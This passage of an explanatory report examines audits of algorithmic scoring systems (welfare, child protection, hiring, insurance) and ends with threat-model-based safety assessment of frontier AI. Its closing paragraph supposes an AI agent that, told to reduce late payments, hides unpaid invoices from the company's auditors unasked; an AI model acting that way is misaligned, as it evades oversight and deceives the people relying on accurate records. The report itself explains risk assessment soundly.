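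This does not prove that the system failed. The interval includes zero effect, but it also includes a benefit that any school would welcome. The comparison also leaves out any benefit the system had for students in all categories, for instance by getting a district to pay more attention to dropout in general.

The result may have been weak because schools had too little guidance and money to help the students the system flagged. About two thirds of districts regularly logged on to the system, but logging on doesn't by itself provide support such as tutoring. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems, in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on suspensions or low grades. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by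 7 percentage points. That trial tested predictions together with the advice that followed, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needs individual scores. Facts about schools and districts predicted dropout almost as well as the full model, and within a school, individual characteristics were only weakly related to graduation. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of all dropouts in the state. They argue that the state could prevent at least as many dropouts by choosing students according to their school environment. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be "much more actionable", since a state can direct money or training to a whole school.

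The argument depends on help working equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works best for students who have only just started to miss classes, schools can't identify them from a school average, but might be able to from individual data. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying it to a place like New York City.

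Their fairness results again show that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when people use it. Predictions were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, but the pattern of errors meant that schools following the system could have prioritized White students over non-White students at equal risk.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes how the city tried to build a fair system for checking welfare applications after biased algorithms elsewhere in the Dutch welfare system had harmed innocent people. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the system, called Smart Check, labelled each application as worth investigating or not, which is different from predicting fraud. It used 15 data points on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers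 trained it on past applications to find patterns associated with those that had required further investigation. A model trained this way can learn earlier staff's habits about whom to investigate, as well as signs that an applicant is ineligible.

No one could lose their benefits because of the label alone. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the label too much.

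Before the pilot, the city compared how the model and its existing process treated groups defined by characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth. That is a sensible baseline, since the city would have kept the existing process if it had rejected the model. An early version produced biased results and the city revised it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The developers also made changes after the Participatieraad, a council representing the people most affected, identified variables that could lead to discrimination. The city concluded that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all the sensitive characteristics it examined.

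The pilot ran on real applications from April to July 2023, and some biases remained, including one against women. A correction can fail like this because developers fit it to past applicants. Suppose they adjust a model until it wrongly flags equal shares of the men and women in past applications. If more of the women who apply next year have an unusual housing situation, and the model treats that as suspicious, it will wrongly flag a larger share of women than men.

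Accounts differ on whether the city stopped because the system failed technically or because elected politicians rejected it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective in the pilot. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam reports positive results on the chosen metrics and attributes the end of the project to the city council, whose concerns echoed those of the Participatieraad. Both accounts could be partly right if the chosen metrics left out something councillors cared about.

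The city's register entry marks the system as out of use but still lists equal treatment and effectiveness among the system's advantages, and it gives no results from the pilot. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

### Do staff correct the score?

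Amsterdam had three employees review the label before the decision. Many organisations offer human oversight as reassurance, and some laws require it. A reviewer can correct a bad score, defer to it or ignore it. Some of the best evidence on which of these happens comes from child welfare agencies, although the three can be hard to tell apart.

#### A tool that showed the wrong numbers

Staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on the predicted risks that the child would be the subject of another report or be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal scored 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, so staff had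 sometimes seen the wrong score.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and studied 11,802 reports. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases in which the correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

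These figures are good evidence that staff did not blindly follow the score, but they don't prove that anyone noticed a mistake. The underestimated families probably had worse histories, which staff could read in the county's records. A worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated those families more often.

Staff still made some use of the tool. After its introduction, they investigated around 45 per cent of reports, as before, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases whose correct score called for a supervisor's approval.

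Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the data in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They found that the fault had not affected cases at random. Among cases with the same correct score, staff were more likely to investigate those with an underestimated score than those with no error. A falsely low score is unlikely to have led to more investigations, so the affected families were probably at higher risk than even their correct scores implied.

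The two papers also give different impressions of false alarms, where the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval. In the first, staff investigated 57 per cent of false alarms, compared with 66 per cent of all cases where the tool required approval, which suggests that they resisted some of the errors. In the second, staff investigated false alarms more often than similar cases without the requirement, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. That hints at deference to the tool, but there were only 41 such cases and the result was not statistically conclusive. Both could be true if staff resisted some false alarms and deferred to the tool on others.

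The second paper also compares staff decisions with full automation. With the tool, staff investigated 62 per cent of reports involving Black children and 53 per cent of other reports. If the county had investigated the reports with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 per cent. The gap was also 9 points before the tool was introduced, so staff kept it from growing but did not reduce it.

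Allegheny's staff had several advantages. They heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Those records could also expose the fault. A biased label is much harder to spot from a single case, and doctors in the care-management programme did little to correct for one. An agency whose data system contains the same distortions as its model therefore can't take reassurance from the Allegheny results.

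#### Listening to the discussions

Statistics on decisions don't show what staff were thinking. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues obtained transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's removal from home within two years. These teams discussed each report, then looked at the score and made a final decision.

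Caseworkers welcomed scores that confirmed their view. They found mid-range scores useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When an extreme score contradicted them, they usually dismissed it, arguing that the model relied too much on the past or lacked information about the current report. They decided not to investigate one child with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

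Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at injuries it could not explain. In the other, a score of 20 prompted staff to alert colleagues who were already investigating the family. Teams discussed some of the 207 reports without a score, so these figures don't show how often a high score changed a decision.

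Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound, such as that the model did not use the current report. Others rested on mistakes, such as the belief that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when the model had no data on criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

Final decisions had no significant association with the scores. Eiermann and colleagues take this as a sign that staff did not let the scores sway them. But the result is odd, because if caseworkers were judging the same risk that the model predicted, their decisions should have tended to agree with the scores even if no one had ever seen them. The sample may have been too small to detect this agreement, or staff may have been judging something else. The model used a family's history to predict removal over two years, while staff decided whether the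 current report called for an investigation. If that difference explains the result, staff could reasonably have ignored the score because its target didn't fit their decision.

The transcripts come from one county soon after it adopted the tool, and staff knew that researchers were recording them. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot elsewhere in which caseworkers for jobseekers also largely disregarded a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each person. They also cite interviews and observations in child welfare agencies where staff manipulated a tool's inputs to get the result they wanted, and a log would record those decisions as agreement with the score.

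#### What the trials add

A randomised trial can establish whether access to a score changes decisions without relying on staff accounts. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with access to the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while decisions on lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

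This is the strongest evidence here that a score can improve decisions, and it shows that indifference like Douglas County's isn't inevitable. The Northampton supervisors saw the score alongside the case records, while the Douglas County teams saw it only after they had reached a view. That may have mattered, but the counties also differ in their staff, their tools and the decisions at stake. Some of the fall in later reports could have occurred even if the original home was no safer, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour or teacher might report.

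Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 per cent. The fall was concentrated among children with relatively low risk, and among Black and Hispanic children. It could mean that agencies made fewer unwarranted interventions or that they missed more abuse, and county totals can't distinguish between the two.

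People also make serious mistakes when they judge cases without a score. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a field experiment, with a sample of 4,681, that randomized whether screening teams could consult a score. They note that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. An agency that drops a flawed score because staff ignore it would still have to deal with those missed cases.

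The Allegheny fault was so informative because no agency could ethically show staff deliberately wrong scores in real abuse cases to see who notices. Researchers could plant errors in invented cases, but staff may be less careful when no child is at risk. A more practical design would have staff record a provisional decision, then randomly show the score to only some of them before they make the final decision. The agency could then follow up the cases in which staff changed their minds, including a random sample of those they decided not to investigate.

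## Which rules govern audits and later uses of a score?

Researchers, or the organisations themselves, chose to do most of the audits described so far. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. The employer has to hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor has to compare how often the software favours people of different sexes and races, but doesn't have to check whether the scores are relevant to the job.

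### What the impact ratio measures

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software puts through. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the call centre, and 500 of the men and 420 of the women score above the cut-off. The selection rates are 50 and 42 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.84. If the company instead chose 920 applicants at random, it would expect to pick about 460 men and 460 women, a ratio of 1.00. Random selection does better than the software on this test, although it measures nothing about the applicants. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that random predictions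 pass any test that only compares selection rates.

A biased score can also have a perfect impact ratio. In the earlier example of 200 past hires, the job score rated 42 people of each sex low, so its impact ratio would be 1.00, even though capable women were rated low three times as often as capable men.

The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women score at least 50. If recruiters never interview anyone below 50, the ratio in practice is 0.70, but an auditor who uses the official cut-off of 40 will still report 0.84.

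### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. Employers and software vendors often aim for 0.8 anyway, because of a convention called the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim trace it to guidelines on hiring tests that US federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies would generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the test disadvantaged a group. If a test had no adverse impact, the agencies didn't require the employer to show that it was valid. Validating a test was complex and expensive, so employers had a strong incentive to keep the ratio high enough to avoid having to do so.

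The agencies called this a rule of thumb, and US courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. In a lawsuit, once applicants establish a statistical disparity, the employer can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

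One weakness of the four-fifths rule is that it ignores sample size. Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.84. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand times. With 100 of each, it would do so about a quarter of the time. When the groups are small, even a fair lottery can fail the rule. If 50 men and 50 women each have a 46 per cent chance of selection, one group's rate will fall below four fifths of the other's about three times in ten.

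The rule is also stricter for selective employers. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, a company that hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, while one that hires 90 per cent and 73 per cent passes with 0.81. For every 1,000 Black applicants, the first company hires five fewer than it would at its white hiring rate, and the second hires 170 fewer.

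The result depends on the test data as well as the model. A developer that expects a low ratio can add well-qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group to the test data, which raises the group's selection rate without changing how the model treats anyone. New York's rules leave some room for such choices. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, an employer can exclude particular periods from the data if it discloses this, and the auditor decides how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the problems they met when building software to run these audits.

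One important advantage of comparing selection rates is that biased labels can't distort the comparison. Suppose a company trains a model on the past decisions of managers who undervalued women. The model may predict those decisions equally well for men and women, and so pass an accuracy test. A low impact ratio would still prompt someone to ask why the model rejects so many women.

Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep the comparison and add three tests before an employer starts using a model. The developer would report the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and the result of a calibration test between groups like the one in the care-management audit. These tests require known outcomes, so a developer can run them on past data, but an employer can't run them on applicants the model has rejected.

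All three tests rely on the label, so they would have missed the bias in the call centre's retention score. Raghavan and Kim also want developers to document how they defined the label and to check whether the best model for one group differs greatly from the best model for another. Such a difference can be a sign of label bias. They argue that passing an audit shouldn't protect an employer from a later discrimination claim, partly because applicants may differ from the people in the test data.

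### Compliance in New York

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check whether 391 employers had published audits in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use this kind of software, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It would cover the call centre's software, which automatically rejects everyone who scores below 40. If recruiters instead gave the score the same weight as a typing test and an interview, the law wouldn't cover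 the software.

Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell a violation from an exemption. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their inquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used scoring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law may have had effects that a count of audits doesn't show.

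The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, possibly most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the researchers don't know why.

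Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low ratio, but an applicant could use one as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day, and a lawsuit could cost much more. If employers publish mainly favourable audits, the reports can't show how biased hiring software is in general. They also contain little information about some minorities, because auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason.

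The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance could differ for shop or warehouse jobs. The students also searched only a few months after the law took effect. A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering July 2023 to June 2025, suggests enforcement remained weak.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's public hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Both reviews covered only companies listed as having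 published audits, so neither could show how many other employers should have published one but didn't.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to look for violations without complaints, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

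The city may now enforce its rules more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but they would still report impact ratios rather than validity.

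### nH Predict and the end of coverage

Even a well-designed audit applies only to the use the auditor examined. When the call centre's training department began using a hiring score to choose whom to coach, nobody had tested the score for that purpose. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group alleges a change of use with much more serious consequences.

The case is about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The tool comes from naviHealth, which belongs to Optum. Optum also sold the care-management algorithm in the 2019 study. UnitedHealth used nH Predict in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the standard Medicare programme.

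An estimate of how long patients will need care can be useful for planning discharges and still be a bad rule for ending coverage. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that a group of patients will need 17 days of care on average, and half of them need more. A nursing home could use the figure to plan its beds, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut off half the patients too early, even though the forecast was correct. The training labels may also be a problem, because the length of a past stay can depend on when an insurer stopped paying as well as on when the patient recovered.

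#### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he no longer needed it. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

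Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For an average stay of 20 days, the margin was about five hours.

If the account is right, the target made staff treat a forecast as an instruction. It would also have made the tool's accuracy almost impossible to judge from later records. When staff end each stay close to the predicted date, the recorded stays match the predictions whether or not patients were ready to leave. An auditor would need evidence other than the length of stay, such as how well patients could walk when coverage ended or how many soon returned to hospital.

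The often repeated "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, if 100,000 patients lost coverage, 200 would appeal and 180 would win, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The patients who appealed may have had much stronger cases than the rest, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

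Reversals are also common elsewhere in Medicare Advantage. Potter notes that its insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12 per cent of those denials, and that more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. A high reversal rate justifies examining how an insurer makes decisions, but it doesn't prove that an algorithm caused the mistakes.

#### UnitedHealth's defence and the court's rulings

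UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, and in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims, some because federal Medicare law takes precedence over state law, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken*. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth stated in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke that promise.

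UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery, the process in which each side has to hand over evidence, to whether the company had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025. It expected splitting discovery to cause delay and duplication, according to Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

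The case was at a fairly early stage in the second half of 2026. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent a class of patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth later sought to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a regulator has accepted. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, argues that the request came more than a year too late.

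None of these rulings decides whether nH Predict was accurate or whether UnitedHealth used it improperly. The court may not have to judge the tool's accuracy to resolve the surviving claims, because they concern whether the insurer kept its contractual promises (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The insurer could be liable for letting an algorithm make decisions it had promised to leave to clinicians, even if the algorithm was accurate. A specific promise about who decides can be easier to enforce than a general standard of validity.

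UnitedHealth and Humana, both large Medicare Advantage insurers, used nH Predict and face similar class actions over it. If one insurer used the estimate to plan discharges and the other used it to set end dates, the second insurer's patients would learn very little from an audit at the first.

### Tying a score to its purpose

Organisations can prevent, or at least notice, an untested change of use in several ways. The simplest is for the developer to state the intended use in enough detail that someone can tell when a deployer departs from it. For the call centre, the statement should specify that the score ranks applicants for interviews in one city, with a cut-off of 40, and that nobody has tested it for coaching, promotion or dismissal. A description such as "supports talent decisions" is too vague because it would permit almost any use.

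The developer should also consider foreseeable misuse, meaning uses that it doesn't recommend but can easily predict. Managers who have a score for every employee are likely to use it for other purposes. The developer could make this harder by deleting applicants' scores once recruitment ends, or by telling recruiters whom to interview without showing them the scores.

The statement is most useful alongside documentation of the label. If the call centre's training department could read that the score predicts whether someone will still work there after a year, it might realise that a low score doesn't indicate poor telephone skills. In its voluntary risk management framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document a system's intended purposes and to decide explicitly whether to go ahead with it.

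Deployers often can't supply this information themselves because they rent the software. New York's law places its duties on employers, but Wright and colleagues note that neither employers nor the auditors they hire typically have access to the vendor's training data. Buyers can ask for access in the contract. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recommend that public bodies' contracts guarantee access to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing, and allow an institution to change supplier or shut a system down without losing essential data. A large city can probably insist on such terms more easily than a small employer.

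Contracts could also restrict how the deployer uses a score. The vendor might forbid the call centre from using the score for dismissals, or require it to pay for new tests first. But a vendor that earns money each time a customer requests a score has little reason to enforce such terms.

Public registers let outsiders find out which systems exist and what they are for. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies should publish who owns a system, why they use it, and what data and risks it involves. New York City has no central register of the hiring audits its law requires. Students who searched for these audits often gave up after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages.

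Registers can be incomplete or vague. New York's separate annual list of the algorithms that city agencies use reached a record length in March 2026, but City & State (2026) reports that it relies on agencies to declare their own tools. DWP's entry for its Universal Credit fraud model describes the model's label too vaguely to help.

An auditor needs logs to check whether the actual use of a score matches the stated use. The system would have to record who requested each score and why, because a log of recruiters' decisions alone wouldn't show that the training department had also started looking up scores. For a tool like nH Predict, a useful log would contain the projected end date, the date the clinician first proposed and the final date. If the last two almost always matched the projection, the auditor could look for targets or other pressure on staff.

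When the use of a score changes, someone has to test the score again. New York requires a new audit every year, which is simple to administer but isn't tied to when changes happen. If an employer moved its cut-off a month after an audit, applicants could face the new cut-off for 11 months before anyone checked it. A better rule would also require a new audit when the deployer changes the decision, the cut-off, the model or the population covered. Even a new target for staff can change how they use a score. It would be sensible for whoever changes the use to be responsible for the new evidence, since the original developer may not know about the change.

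Affected people can sometimes spot a wrong use the organisation has missed, but they need a practical way to object. Wright and colleagues point out that New York employers have to tell applicants how to request an alternative to the software, but don't have to provide one unless another law requires it. If the alleged appeal rate in the nH Predict case is right, 998 of every 1,000 patients never challenged a decision. An insurer could learn far more about its errors by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

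### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses some of these tools for systems it classes as high-risk. It provides for conformity assessments, which check a system against the law's requirements, and for fundamental-rights impact assessments by some deployers. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, these deployers must describe the context of use, identify the groups affected, assess the risks to them, and plan how to reduce those risks and provide redress.

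Asking a deployer to describe its context of use goes further than New York's Local Law 144, under which an auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing what the employer does with people who pass the cut-off. To write the description, the deployer has to think about the decision itself, and a later auditor can compare the description with the logs. For example, an insurer that had described a tool as an aid to discharge planning would find it harder to explain a rule that staff must follow the tool's dates.

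But a deployer can describe a use accurately without justifying it. The Act encourages deployers to involve affected groups "where appropriate" but does not generally require it. A deployer that doesn't consult patients may never hear from them that an average length of stay is a poor guide to when a particular person can safely go home.

In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu reported that a political agreement had postponed the high-risk requirements to allow time to complete standards and guidance. They want the EU to use this time to improve the assessments, including by making the participation of affected groups mandatory for important public uses.

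### Should an audit ask who chose the objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits usually begin too late, after an institution has decided what a system should predict. An auditor may then certify that the system does this consistently and with similar error rates for each group, and the public may take the result as approval of the whole policy. They call this "bias laundering", but don't mean that auditors deliberately hide discrimination. They propose a "power test" with four questions:

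1. **Who defined the problem?** The audit would name the people who chose the objective, the alternatives they considered, and the proxies they used and why.
2. **Who controls the system?** It would disclose who owns the data, the model and the computing infrastructure.
3. **Who benefits, and who bears the errors?** It would count costs that the system shifts onto other people, such as the time that applicants spend on appeals.
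4. **Who can contest a decision?** It would check that people can get information, reach a human with the authority to change the decision, and receive a remedy in time to help them.

Their main example is the 2019 care-management study. To answer the first question, someone at the hospital would have had to write down why next year's costs were a good measure of who needed a nurse. A written answer wouldn't have guaranteed a better choice, since a manager could sincerely have replied that the programme was meant to save money, but it would have given doctors and patients something specific to dispute.

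Such an audit would cost more than calculating a ratio, though some of the questions take little work to answer. A developer can name its proxy and the person who approved it in one page. Working out who bears the burdens could take a study as large as the evaluations of Wisconsin's dropout warnings. Ragnedda and Ruiu hope to limit the expense by adding the questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, without creating a new regulator. But New York's department blamed limited resources for its approach to enforcing a much simpler law, so regulators may struggle to check the answers.

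Vendors may also object that the test would expose trade secrets. This is a weak reason to withhold the objective, because saying that a model "predicts days of care after hospital" reveals almost nothing about how it works. Keeping code or detailed inputs out of public reports is easier to justify, especially for a fraud agency, since people could use them to avoid detection. An auditor could examine this material confidentially and publish the conclusions, but the public would then have to trust an auditor whom the vendor or deployer may be paying.

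The hardest problem is that an auditor could end up deciding policy. Technical expertise gives an auditor no special authority to decide whether a city should investigate more welfare claims or an insurer should put savings ahead of longer care. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to consider whether a system's target is legitimate, and they want affected communities to have a say in the objective before anyone deploys the system. They don't explain who should decide when a community and an elected government disagree.

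An audit would be easier to defend if the auditor reported who chose the objective, what evidence they had and which alternatives they rejected, and left the decision to people accountable for it. Amsterdam's welfare experiment worked roughly this way, at least according to the account in which the city council ended it over concerns that the chosen metrics didn't resolve. A private employer has no equivalent of a council, so its audit would need to go to a regulator or to workers' representatives to have a similar effect. The employer would also have a reason to answer the auditor's questions vaguely. Admitting that it chose retention as the objective because the data were cheap could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, as could publishing an impact ratio of 0.7.

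## How does threat-model-based safety assessment work?

In a threat-model-based assessment, evaluators start with a harm, such as a large cyberattack, and assess whether a system makes it more likely. This differs from an audit of a hiring or insurance score, in which auditors start with the system and examine what its score measures. Starting with a harm suits general-purpose AI models, which can write code, letters and lab instructions and so have no single intended target to compare with their outputs. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of these, now use the method to decide what to release.

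### Origins in computer security

The method comes from computer security. Engineers can't protect a system against everyone, so they write down who might attack it, what those people want and what access they have, then judge the defences against that description. For example, a locked office door may keep out a passer-by but not an employee with a key.

A safety assessment is only as good as its threat model. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, recounts how academic cryptographers spent about two decades judging systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 the computer scientist Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines, which relied heavily on cryptography. Almost none of the thieves had broken the mathematics; they had exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures. The cryptographers' proofs were correct,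 but they addressed a kind of attacker that banks rarely faced.

In September 2023, AI companies began publishing their own protocols for assessing severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such protocols, and four more joined later. METR counts twelve companies that have published one.

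### A worked example

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its new model to trick companies into paying false invoices. The developer first identifies the actors, here 200 gangs that already commit this fraud. It then traces the path to harm, in which a gang has to choose a company, write a convincing request, answer the accountant's questions and collect the money. The model could help a lot with the request and the answers but hardly at all with collecting the money, so the developer focuses its assessment on the correspondence.

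Each gang runs 10 campaigns a year, of which 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $40,000. The expected loss is

200 × 10 × 0.02 × $40,000 = $1.6 million a year

If half the gangs adopt the model and their success rate rises to 5 per cent, the loss becomes

(1,000 × 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.02) × $40,000 = $2.8 million a year

The developer can learn about only some of these inputs by testing the model.

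| Input | Value | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | Police and bank records |
| Campaigns per gang | 10 | Police and bank records. A test can show how much work the model saves, but not what gangs do with the spare time. |
| Success rate without the model | 2% | Records of failed and successful frauds |
| Success rate with the model | 5% | Partly a model test |
| Share of gangs that adopt it | Half | Investigators' knowledge of the gangs, and the price and availability of other tools |
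| Loss per success | $40,000 | Victims and insurers |

Testing the model alone can't establish even the 5 per cent figure. The developer might recruit accountants for an exercise and find that they approve 8 of 100 false requests written without the model and 20 of 100 written with it. This 2.5-fold increase matches the rise from 2 to 5 per cent, but it applies to real fraud only if accountants are as careful in the exercise as at work and the gangs' other steps go as well as before.

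The outside inputs can matter more than the test result. For the same result in the exercise with the accountants, the annual loss is $1.84 million if only one gang in ten adopts the model, but $4.8 million if half adopt it and use the time they save to run twice as many campaigns.

The developer next sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. Suppose it will accept at most $500,000 a year in extra losses. If half the gangs adopt the model, each extra percentage point in their success rate adds $400,000 a year, so the threshold is a success rate of 3.25 per cent. If one in ten adopts it, each point adds only $80,000 and the threshold is 8.25 per cent. A model that raises the success rate to 5 per cent crosses the first threshold but stays well below the second.

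The developer assumes that half the gangs would adopt the model, and it adds safeguards such as identity checks and monitoring for signs of fraud. If these reduce the share of gangs that get useful help from half to a tenth, the extra loss falls from $1.2 million to $240,000. This is the residual risk, and it is within the limit. But if a rival sells an equally capable model without safeguards, the gangs can switch to it, and total losses may stay close to $2.8 million whatever the first developer does.

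Fraud is common enough to count, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic risks such as attempts to cause a pandemic. Assessors of these risks therefore can't fill in most of the table, and they usually describe their thresholds in words instead.

### Misuse, accidents and harmful behaviour by the model

The gangs are an example of misuse, in which a person intends the harm and the model helps. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a company's payment assistant misreads an invoice and pays the wrong account. A model can also behave harmfully itself. For example, an AI agent told to reduce late payments might hide unpaid invoices from the company's auditors without being asked.

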